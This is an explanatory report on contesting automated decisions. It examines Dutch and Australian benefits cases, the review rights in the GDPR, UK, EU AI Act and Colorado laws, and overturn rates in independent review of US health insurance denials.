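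The early cases, such as one in which parents could account for only €1,600 of €60,000, did not look like a scandal. The law did not specify what should happen when parents failed to prove their costs, and Parliament had deliberately left out a hardship clause, against the advice of the Council of State's own advisory division. The court still had little experience of these disputes when it adopted the authority's strict, all-or-nothing reading. It kept to that reading in later cases, where the gaps were much smaller. One family could not account for about €2,174 (14%) of the €15,937 it received for 2014, and it owed the full €15,937.

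Between 2013 and 2015, judges in Rotterdam were already asking whether repayments were in proportion to the fault, and their court wrote to the higher court to explain why. The two courts discussed the letter at an informal meeting in February 2014, but the Rotterdam court never received a reply, and the higher court's rulings did not address its arguments. Judges and lawyers inside the higher court debated its approach intensively in 2014 and 2016. Some recalled that it was difficult to raise their unease about the results because colleagues put so much weight on consistency.

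The Raad van State identifies other reasons for the delay, which it says are not excuses:

- When judges asked what repayment would do to a family, the tax authority's representatives said that parents could pay what they could afford for 24 months and would then be free of the rest, unless they had been grossly careless or worse. But the authority's calculation left out some of the parents' other debts, so families could still face forced collection.
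- A different court handled disputes about collection, so the judges who approved the debts saw little of what followed.
- From 2015 the court steered about 100 cases towards settlement. That helped those families and relieved the pressure to change the rule for everyone else. Nobody kept a register of the settlements, and the lower courts did not know about them.

In October 2019 the court reinterpreted the law and told the authority to weigh proportionality. It also gave parents who had already lost a way to reopen their cases. Two years later it apologised for failing to give parents the legal protection they could expect. Parliament has added the missing hardship provisions, and in 2025 ministers were still working on changes to the benefits system, as the Dutch government's *Nader rapport inzake het voorstel van wet* shows.

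Legal scholars disagree about whether the court was free to rule otherwise before then, though most who have written about it think the original reading was wrong. The court later found room for proportionality in the same provisions, which supports the majority's view. But hardly any of those scholars had objected before October 2019. A court that hears mainly from a confident public authority and from parents with incomplete paperwork can go a long time without hearing the best argument against its position.

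### Australian jobseekers' payments after Robodebt

While the royal commission was investigating Robodebt, another Australian benefits system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, was cancelling payments unlawfully. The framework requires jobseekers to attend appointments, apply for jobs and complete other tasks to keep their benefits. Those who repeatedly fail to do so without a reasonable excuse can lose at least four weeks of payments. Until April 2022 the law required officials to impose this penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was appropriate. For example, someone who missed a morning appointment but came in later that day might deserve to keep the payment.

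The software followed fixed rules that were right until the law changed, and nobody updated it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that an official still decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that there was none, the software cancelled the payment at once, and neither the official nor the software considered the new question raised by the change in law. This happened to 964 people.

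The employment department's policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew about the automation, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording implied. Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, asked about the removal of "must" in April 2021 but seems to have accepted the reply that nothing would change in practice. After that, routine quality checks were unlikely to find the fault because both agencies thought the automated procedure was lawful.

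Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and almost ten months to pause the cancellations. It had a draft of that advice by March 2024, and the Ombudsman concluded that by then it should have acted without delay. The department did not tell the Ombudsman until late November 2024, so the public official best placed to investigate became involved only after the cancellations had stopped.

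A tribunal could hear these cases, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the standard cancellation letter gave no detailed reasons and mentioned review in small print at the end. The letter was labelled a notice of a decision under social security law. This was meant to tell recipients that they could go to the tribunal, but the Ombudsman doubted that many would understand it. In one of four recorded interviews that investigators watched, the official imposed a penalty without mentioning review. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but on average 16% of the people using the employment service.

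The department began contacting the 964 people in June 2025. By 1 December, 604 of them had received a total of A$872,964, or about A$1,445 each. The Ombudsman called this approach unfair because people who wanted more had to prove losses from up to three years earlier, even though the agencies had made the mistake.

Reform has been slow. The 2022 law also required the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations to adopt a Digital Protections Framework, with safeguards for people dealing with automated services. The department consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses afterwards. Most of A$44 million in new funding will go towards human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026). In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, said the power used for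 the 964 cancellations would stay paused until early 2027.

Other penalties have already returned. On 26 October 2026 the department regained the power to cancel people's payments if they do not get back in touch within four weeks of being told to. Before the pause, officials used the same rules to cancel more than 80,000 payments in a single year, according to *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026). Welfare groups had asked the government to abandon the restart because of unresolved legal concerns and weak safeguards, according to *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (The Point, 2026).

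### Four causes

| Main cause | Case | Outside body available | What stopped the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable route | Michigan | Administrative law judges | The agency ended computer-only findings after a federal lawsuit |
| No usable route | Australian jobseekers | Tribunal | Legal advice on another matter, then a pause |
| Route controlled by the owner | Horizon | Criminal courts, with evidence from the Post Office and Fujitsu | A group lawsuit |
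| Rulings ignored | Robodebt | Tribunal | A test case in the Federal Court |
| Adjudicator deferred | Dutch childcare benefits | Administrative courts | The highest court reversed its own line |

The causes overlap. Criminal courts also deferred when they presumed Horizon was reliable, and Dutch judges relied on the tax authority for information about the parents' finances. But a fix for one problem may do nothing for another. Clearer letters would have helped people in Michigan but not the Dutch parents, who knew exactly what the authority wanted from them.

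Robodebt and the Dutch scandal suggest that an independent adjudicator is not enough. The Australian tribunal was outside the department, looked at the evidence afresh and made binding decisions, and its members often got the answer right. But it had no way to apply a ruling to other people with the same kind of debt. Doing so would have saved many people from unlawful debts. The Dutch court's rulings did determine how the law was applied across the country, so its mistake spread and Rotterdam's better reading of the law could not prevail. Parents there needed a court that answered its critics and found out what its rulings did to families.

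Most of this software was very simple, but that makes little difference to these failures of process. A letter sent to an old address is just as useless when a neural network prompted it, and a department can ignore rulings about a learned model as easily as rulings about an average.

Errors in a machine-learning model can be harder to find than the error in income averaging. Carney could show what was wrong with averaging using "simple mathematics", and the same reasoning applied to every debt that rested on an average. A machine-learning model may be wrong about one claimant and right about the next, with no single rule for a tribunal to strike down, and its behaviour may change when the vendor retrains it. Horizon is probably a better guide to such errors, even though it involved no machine learning. Its bugs affected some branches and not others, and a subpostmaster with one unexplained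 shortfall could not tell whether a software fault or theft had caused it. The pattern became visible only when hundreds of people compared their cases and an expert could read the error log.

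## Do laws on automated decisions require an outside adjudicator?

Mostly not. European data protection law and a new Colorado statute entitle many people to have a human reconsider an automated decision, but the deploying organisation supplies the human. The EU's AI Act offers an explanation and an authority to complain to, with no right to a review. Some narrower laws do send disputes outside, such as Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers decisions by online platforms. (The EU's Platform Work Directive and California's SB 947 deal separately with workers.)

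Courts and regulators stand behind most of these laws, so it matters what they can do for one person with one refusal.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention "on the part of the controller", express a point of view and contest the decision. The controller is the body that decides why and how to use someone's data, usually the organisation that deploys the system. It could pay an outsider to do the review,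 but Article 22 does not require that, or even a reviewer who had no part in choosing the software.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves out many decisions. Suppose Ruth lived in Germany and a nurse read the program's prediction before refusing her stay. The insurer could argue that a person had made the decision, so Ruth had no right to a review under the article. European regulators do not count a token signature as human involvement. But the article probably would not apply if the nurse did weigh the prediction, even if the nurse trusted it too much.

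It is also unclear who makes a decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it worked, but kept the weight of each factor secret and argued that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court wanted to close the gap that SCHUFA's argument would leave, where the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency that could explain it would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22.

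The ruling could make a vendor responsible for a human review when buyers follow its predictions closely. That helps, because the vendor knows more about the system than the buyer does. The Court's later Dun & Bradstreet ruling addressed what the vendor must then explain. But the vendor would be reviewing its own score, which is no more independent than a bank reviewing its own refusal. The applicant may also struggle to show that the bank drew strongly on the score, since the bank holds the evidence.

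Someone who cannot resolve a dispute with the organisation can complain to the national data protection authority or sue. The authority can order the organisation to carry out a review it had refused, correct the data or stop using the system. It can also fine the organisation up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A court can order compliance and award compensation. The GDPR does not make either responsible for deciding whether the applicant should have got the loan. Courts that hear challenges to public agencies' decisions can often annul them, but under other laws.

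### Ireland's right to request an appeal

Irish law uses the word "appeal". The GDPR lets countries authorise solely automated decisions by law if they add safeguards, and Ireland set out its safeguards in section 57 of the Data Protection Act 2018. According to the Irish Statute Book's *Rights in relation to automated decision making*, the section covers decisions that a law authorises or requires, except those that grant what the person asked for. The controller must make arrangements for people to make representations, request human intervention and "request to appeal the decision". It must comply with requests for human intervention or an appeal, and tell the person the outcome of an appeal in writing.

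Section 57 does not specify who must hear the appeal. Because it lists an appeal separately from human intervention, a court might decide that the appeal needs a different reviewer, or at least a fresh decision. It would be harder to argue that the reviewer must come from outside the controller. The controller arranges the appeal and announces the outcome, so it could plausibly comply by asking a more senior employee to review the decision. Someone whose bank relied on a contract as the basis for its automated decision would not have even this right, and would have to use Article 22's ordinary safeguards.

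### The UK's Article 22C

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, British organisations have generally been able to make significant decisions by software alone without one of the EU's three justifications, although tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. Article 22C requires organisations to give people information about any such decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. As in the EU, the intervention is "on the part of the controller".

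The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a fairly demanding internal review in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). The reviewer should understand the system's limits, have the authority to change the decision, and consider both the data the system used and any new evidence from the affected person. The organisation should record how the review was done. It has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. Spot checks do not meet the requirement, because the affected person has to be able to start the review.

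The guidance does not ask for a reviewer from another team or organisation. It suggests that organisations track how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may indicate a fault in the system. That is sensible, but a low rate of changes would be poor evidence that the system works, because reviewers who share the organisation's trust in its software will rarely change a decision.

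The ICO also distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision, from human intervention, which comes after it. If a person was meaningfully involved, the decision was not solely automated and Article 22C does not apply. An organisation can therefore avoid offering a review by having a competent person take part in the original decision. Applicants may be better off if that person catches mistakes, but those affected by a mistake the person misses are worse off, because Article 22C does not entitle them to a review.

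### Articles 85 and 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act avoids the problem with "solely" because it covers decisions that a deploying organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list, even if a person took part. The list includes many uses in hiring, education, credit and public benefits. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, but the article gives them no right to have the decision reconsidered.

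Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that an organisation has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the kind of regulator that polices unsafe products. The authority must take complaints into account. It can make a company correct a system or withdraw it from the market, but it has no duty to rule on the complainant's own case.

Articles 85 and 86 are due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Article 86 may be of little use for some time. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on listed high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would not change the start date of Articles 85 and 86, but it would postpone the rules that define a high-risk system. A company could then argue before December 2027 that none of its systems yet counts as high-risk.

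### Colorado's meaningful human review

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lets a person request a review if software "materially influenced" a decision that went against them. The software's output must have been more than a trivial factor and must have affected the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring the person. The right applies even if a human signed off on the decision, so on this point the law is much wider than the GDPR. It covers decisions made from 1 January 2027 and replaces a broader 2024 AI law that the state never implemented.

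But the law has large exceptions. It lists insurance and health care among the areas it covers but exempts organisations subject to the federal health privacy law, including health insurers, except when they act as employers. If Ruth lived in Denver, the law would not give her a right to a review. It also exempts content moderation and activities related to fraud-prevention technology. A state agency with a system like Michigan's might argue that the fraud-prevention exception covers its fraud findings.

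#### Who reviews, and how

The statute defines meaningful human review as review by an individual "designated by the deployer" who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose, its main limitations, the kinds of data used to produce it and the principal factors behind it. The vendor does not have to reveal source code or other trade secrets.

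This is a serious attempt to deal with automation bias, and much better than a bare right to "a human". But it only lists qualities for an employee or contractor to have. The organisation still appoints and pays the reviewer and controls the case record.

The attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 added a requirement that the reviewer be independent where feasible. According to the law firm Ogletree, this meant that the reviewer should not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. Seyfarth, another law firm, notes that the reviewer also had to work without the system's help. Another manager at the same company would qualify. That would help if the first manager was careless or disliked the applicant, but both would still answer to the same employer.

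*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, reports that the attorney general adopted a revised version of the rules on 19 November. An employer must confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist". The rules also presume that any score the decision-maker saw influenced the decision. An employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker had the time, expertise and authority to reach an independent view, and did so. Staney adds that the rules were not yet final in early December, and that a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

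People also need explanations so that they know what to contest. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required a notice of refusal to give specific reasons and disclose any score that was a principal reason. An organisation that could not explain how the system influenced the decision was in breach. But organisations could ignore new information from the person until they asked for a human review, so someone who only sent in a missing document might get no response.

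#### The "commercially reasonable" limit

The organisation must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the statute does not define. One worrying reading would weaken this duty as an organisation automates more decisions. Suppose an employer uses software to reject 10,000 applicants, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing every rejection would take about 3,300 hours, nearly two years of one person's work, and the employer could argue that this is unreasonable.

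But the employer only has to review the cases of people who ask. If 3% do, the reviews take 100 hours, which is hard to call unreasonable when automation has spared the company from reading 10,000 applications. Whether review is required therefore depends largely on whether the attorney general considers the number of requests a company receives or the number it might receive. The August draft listed several factors to weigh. It also included a presumption in favour of review when a refusal was severe and irreversible and denied someone a basic human need, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. Few rejected job applicants could rely on that presumption, though someone refused housing might.

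Businesses and a supporter of stronger appeals sought opposing changes to the October draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months between publication and the start of the duties, and complained that the state had not estimated their cost. The complaint about cost is fair, because judging what is commercially reasonable requires some idea of what a review costs. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asked for records of what reviewers considered and for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending, but did not ask for an outside adjudicator either.

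#### Enforcement

Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. If a company refuses to provide a review, the attorney general must usually give it 60 days to fix the violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The law gives individuals no new right to sue, but it leaves existing rights in place, so someone who suspects discrimination can still sue under Colorado's anti-discrimination law. If the software misread an application for some other reason, the applicant may have no recourse.

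The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the Act in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The Act applies for only half of that year, and the department has other lawyers, but it could hardly look into many individual complaints with that budget. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

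California has separate privacy regulations that take effect on the same day. Larger businesses there must let people opt out of significant automated decisions or offer them an appeal to a human who can overturn the result (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The regulations have the same gap as the GDPR because they cover only decisions made without human involvement, and the business itself provides the appeal.

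### A treaty and a British bill

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires countries to provide "accessible and effective remedies" when the use of AI violates human rights. Affected people should get enough information to contest a decision and be able to complain to a competent authority. The treaty also requires countries to have oversight bodies that act independently and impartially.

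These provisions could support an outside appeal but do not create one. Each country chooses its own authority and sets its powers. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but countries have more freedom in how they deal with other private companies. It enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, which had not happened by the end of 2025.

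A bill in the British Parliament went further. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced the Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill in September 2024. It would have provided an independent dispute resolution service for people challenging public authorities' algorithmic decisions, but not decisions by banks or employers. The bill had its second reading in the House of Lords in December 2024 and has not become law. Private members' bills like this one seldom do without government support.

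| Law | Decisions covered | Who reviews? | Must the reviewer be independent? | Outside body's power over the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with significant effects | The organisation | No | Can order a review; does not normally decide the case |
| Ireland, section 57 | As above, if a law authorises or requires them | The organisation arranges an appeal | Not stated | As above |
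| UK, Article 22C | Solely automated, with significant effects | The organisation | No | Can enforce the safeguards; does not normally decide the case |
| EU AI Act, Articles 85 and 86 | Based on output from most listed high-risk systems (Article 86) | Nobody | Not applicable | Can act against the system |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Materially influenced by software | Someone the organisation designates | Only of the first decision-maker, where feasible (August draft) | Can penalise a breach |
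| Council of Europe convention | AI use affecting human rights, mainly by public bodies | Each country chooses | Oversight bodies must be | Depends on national law |
| UK bill of 2024 (not law) | Public authorities' algorithmic decisions | A dispute service | Yes | Never settled in law |

### Are courts and regulators enough?

A defender of these laws could say that the independent stage already exists. Judges have more secure positions than anyone a company or trade association might appoint, and they can compel a company to produce documents. The GDPR also requires data protection authorities to be independent. On the same day as its ruling on credit scores, the EU Court of Justice held in another pair of SCHUFA cases that courts must fully review an authority's decision on a complaint. A new tribunal would cost money and might contradict existing ones. A court's ruling can also apply beyond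 one case, unlike C2C's rulings. The ruling on credit scores, for example, applies to every credit agency in the EU.

These are good reasons to keep courts and regulators at the top of the system, but courts and regulators do much less for someone who needs an answer soon. In the credit score case, the German authority rejected the woman's complaint in June 2020. A court in Wiesbaden sent its questions to the Court of Justice in October 2021. The Court of Justice answered in December 2023, and the case then had to go back to Wiesbaden. The ruling clarified the law for millions of other people, but it came three and a half years after the rejection, which is a long time to wait for a loan. Few people would pay a lawyer to take the refusal of a €1,000 loan that far.

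Regulators are cheaper for the complainant but can choose how much to do. In 2023 the Court of Appeal in London ruled, in a case brought by Ben Delo, that the ICO need not reach a final view on the merits of every complaint. The EU Court of Justice requires authorities to handle complaints with care, but held in 2024 that they need not take corrective action over every breach they find. This discretion would be a serious defect in an appeal body, though it makes sense for a regulator that has to choose between thousands of cases.

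Regulators mostly check whether the organisation followed the procedure, so making them faster and better funded would not solve the whole problem. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan, the applicant complains, and the bank gives the file to a trained employee with full authority to change the result. The employee reads everything but makes an honest mistake. The bank has probably complied with Article 22, but the applicant still lacks a loan they should have received. An outside adjudicator who decided the case afresh could correct the mistake without finding that anyone had broken the law.

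That adjudicator would need a standard to apply, and finding one is harder than it seems. Medicare has coverage rules, so C2C can say whether Ruth was entitled to her bed. But hardly anyone is legally entitled to a particular job or loan, and an employer may lawfully prefer another candidate for reasons an outsider would find silly. The adjudicator could at least hold the organisation to its own criteria. Contestability gives the example of an employer that requires twelve months of relevant experience and rejects an applicant whose record shows four. If the applicant actually has fourteen, an outsider can point out the error without choosing whom to hire.

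## What has independent review of health insurance denials shown?

In New York, patients who take an insurer's denial to an outside reviewer win nearly half the time. In 2021, the latest year with a comparable figure, about one in 25 cases that reached the outside reviewer for Medicare's private plans succeeded. Neither figure measures how often insurers are wrong, because most people never appeal a denial and insurers concede many of the strongest cases before an outside reviewer sees them.

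No available dataset separates denials by AI systems from those by simpler software or people, and insurers' published figures do not show which denials a program influenced.

### Two ways to reach an outsider

Private Medicare plans like Ruth's are called Medicare Advantage plans. Nearly all of their members need the insurer's approval before treatment, known as prior authorization, for at least some expensive services. Since January 2026, insurers have had seven days to answer an ordinary request, half the earlier limit, according to *Provider networks and prior authorization in Medicare Advantage* (2024) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. The insurer's reconsideration can take 30 days and the outside review 30 more, so the three decisions alone may take 67 days, or nine in an urgent case.

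The insurer must forward the denials it upholds to the outside reviewer, but it does not have to forward an appeal that it dismisses without deciding, for instance over a missing form. The patient then has 65 days to ask the outside reviewer in writing to review the dismissal, according to CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*. A patient who loses before the outside reviewer can appeal to an administrative law judge, then the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a federal court. The law sets no deadline for the judge or the Council.

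Outside Medicare, patients usually have to request independent review themselves. In Pennsylvania, they must finish the insurer's own appeal and then apply to the state's review programme. The programme overturned half of the denials it reviewed in its first year, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania program helps overturn 50% of health insurance denials in first year*. In New York, independent review also comes after the insurer's first decision and internal appeal. If Ruth had been 60 and privately insured in New York, she would have had to read a second refusal letter in her hospital bed, work out that she could appeal further, and apply.

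Most employer plans offer a similar right, as do plans sold on the marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act (ACA) of 2010. But the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* explains that federal rules limit outside review to denials based on medical necessity, and cites a study in which these made up 5% of all denials. Someone denied coverage because a service is excluded or a referral is missing may have no way to get an outside review.

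### What insurers do with their own denials

Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of nearly 53 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed themselves in 80.7% of the appeals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). (KFF is a health policy research organisation.)

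Insurers reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed, but this doesn't show how often denials were wrong overall, because only 11.5% of the 4.1 million denials were appealed. The reversals came to about 380,000, or 9.3% of all denials. Nobody knows how many of the roughly 3.6 million unappealed denials were correct. Assuming every appeal was decided correctly, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed denials were correct, to 98%, if none were.

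Even the 9% is not a firm minimum because, as KFF points out, some original requests may have lacked the necessary documents. If an insurer refuses a scan because the doctor's notes are missing and approves it when they arrive, both decisions are arguably correct, although the patient has had to wait.

A 2022 study by the federal health department's inspector general, which MedPAC summarises, is a better guide to the error rate. Physicians examined a set of denied requests and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. In some cases the insurer had applied its own criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. In others it had asked for more documents although the file already contained enough. If the same share applied in 2024, insurers would have wrongly denied about 530,000 requests. This is only a rough estimate, because the cases are older and CMS has since restricted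 insurers' use of their own criteria, but 13% is still far below 81%.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of ordinary requests and reversed 67% of the ordinary denials that people appealed. The 67% is not directly comparable with the earlier 81%, which covers every insurer and includes urgent requests, so the drop does not establish that insurers became less willing to reverse denials. The new federal rules also let insurers publish percentages without the underlying counts, so an insurer that reports approving 0% on appeal may have rejected every appeal or received none.

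Comparing types of insurance in the same year is more useful. Insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately run Medicaid plans and 43% in marketplace plans. Of the three, only Medicare Advantage automatically forwards upheld denials to an outside reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that insurers there review appeals more closely because an outsider will see any they reject. Shavell's analysis of appeals with several levels would predict this closer review. But forwarding cannot be the whole explanation, because UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed denials in its Medicaid plans, which lack automatic forwarding, and Kaiser Permanente reversed only 40% in Medicare Advantage.

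### Nursing facilities and naviHealth

The closest evidence to Ruth's case comes from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The inspector general's office examined June 2024 requests to 19 insurers for admission to skilled nursing facilities, and those insurers covered about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026). The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed.

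Reversals therefore account for about 17% of the denials, or 2% of all requests. If unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones, insurers wrongly refused about 11% of all requests. HHS OIG does not estimate where the true rate falls between 2% and 11%, but it concludes that insurers initially denied some patients care they needed, and it is concerned about the people who did not appeal.

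UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, which developed nH Predict, processed half of all the requests as a contractor. It denied 14%, compared with 11% when insurers processed requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own appealed denials. Reversing nearly all of them means the company either made those decisions badly or did not think them worth defending.

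These figures still do not isolate the software's effect, because they cover everything naviHealth did, including the work of its clinicians, and its patients may have differed from those of other contractors. The inspector general asked whether contractors get enough training and oversight, and recommended that CMS find out why denial rates vary so much. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations.

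The same office looked at two more expensive kinds of care, inpatient rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports the office's findings. The table combines them with what traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, paid for an average stay in 2023. The last column is the product of the two before it.

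| Facility | Average payment per stay | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | $24,000 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Insurers deny the expensive stays far more often and reverse those denials far less often. Those stays may also involve harder medical judgements, so money may not be the only reason. But the overturn rate is a poor guide to which denials deserve attention. Nursing facility denials have by far the highest overturn rate, at 95%, yet insurers deny more than half of the requests for the other two kinds of care and seldom reverse those decisions.

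KFF offers another explanation for the 95%. When Medicare's outside reviewer overturns a denial, it hurts the insurer's star rating, a public quality score that also affects how much Medicare pays the insurer. An insurer that expects few appeals can deny care freely and, when someone appeals, back down before the case reaches the reviewer. Even then, the initial denial delays care by five or six days on average.

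Medicare is about to weaken this incentive. CMS will drop both appeals measures starting with the 2029 ratings, which cover 2027, according to Reed Smith's *CMS makes structural changes to Star Ratings system for Medicare Advantage*. If insurers have been conceding to protect their ratings, they should concede less often from 2027 and send more cases to outside review. If the overturn rate doesn't change, the ratings probably had little effect.

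### What outside reviewers decide

In 2021, Medicare's outside reviewer upheld the insurers' position in 96% of urgent and pre-treatment cases, about 50,000 in all, according to MedPAC. Maximus was the contractor then, so the figure does not reflect C2C's record.

State reviewers disagree with insurers much more often. Joseph Dov Bruch of the University of Chicago and colleagues analysed 51,394 New York cases that closed between May 2019 and December 2025, and found that reviewers overturned 46.7% of the denials in whole or in part, according to *Huge Rates of Insurance Denials Get Overturned by Independent Review Experts* (2026) from MHANYS, a New York mental health association. A separate University of California San Francisco team found that reviewers in California, New York, Oregon and Washington overturned 46% of 51,236 denials between 2019 and 2023, according to Becker's Payer Issues'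 *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review*.

The two studies share much of their data, so their similar results are weaker confirmation than they appear. New York supplied 33,259 of the four-state study's cases, or 65%, and most of those probably appear in the New York study too. Adding the two studies' totals would count those cases twice. Overturn rates varied among the other three states, which contributed about 18,000 cases. Reviewers overturned most denials in California but fewer than a third in Washington.

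#### Why 4% and 46% can both be right

In Medicare Advantage, insurers reverse about four in five appealed denials themselves before an outside reviewer sees them. The rest go to the reviewer automatically, including weak cases that patients would have abandoned. In the states, insurers reverse a smaller share, and only patients who believe in their case enough to apply reach the reviewer.

Few denials by marketplace plans reach independent review. In 2024, insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, denied about 85 million in-network claims. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of these denials to their insurers, which upheld 66% of those appealed, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Patients took about 4% of the upheld denials, at least 5,881 cases, to independent review. That is roughly one case for every 14,000 denied claims, though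 many of the denials were for duplicate bills and other administrative reasons.

The table shows what would happen to 1,000 appeals in each system if Medicare's outside reviewer still overturned 4% of cases and marketplace patients who sought outside review won 46% of the time. The 46% is the rate in the four states, used because no national figure exists.

| Stage | Medicare Advantage | Marketplace plans |
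|---|---|---|
| Appeals to the insurer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Insurer reverses its denial | 807 | 340 |
| Case goes to an outside reviewer | 193 | 26 |
| Outside reviewer overturns the denial | 8 | 12 |
| Denial still stands | 185 | 648 |

The outside reviewers overturn about the same number of denials in both systems, although their overturn rates differ more than tenfold. The systems differ mainly in how many denials insurers themselves reverse and how many people drop out. The comparison is rough because the marketplace figures cover bills for past treatment, while the Medicare figures cover treatment that patients still hope to get. Still, the overturn rate at outside review can be low even when most appellants get what they asked for, and high even when nearly everyone drops out before reaching that stage.

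Medicare has a separate appeal route for patients whose insurer cuts a stay short, and its results support this explanation. These appeals go to an outside Medicare contractor, called a Quality Improvement Organization (QIO), before the insurer has a chance to concede. Acentra Health, the QIO for 29 states, sided with patients in 48% of such appeals by Medicare Advantage members, according to the American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note* (2026). The patients are in the same programme and the reviewers also work under federal contracts, yet patients win about as often as in New York. Other differences may also contribute, because deciding whether to end care is different from deciding whether to start it.

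The mix of cases also matters. In a MedPAC sample of denials that the outside reviewer upheld, about half concerned inpatient rehabilitation. Insurers are willing to contest appeals over these expensive stays, but they concede almost every nursing-facility appeal.

Finally, the reviewers may apply different standards. C2C has to follow Medicare's coverage rules, as Maximus did. In the four-state study, reviewers overturned 7.3% of denials of genetic tests for melanoma but 54.8% of those for ovarian cancer. The researchers suggested that a high rate may mean an insurer's policy has fallen behind the medical evidence, in which case the insurer can lose even if it applied its policy correctly.

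#### What a reversal proves

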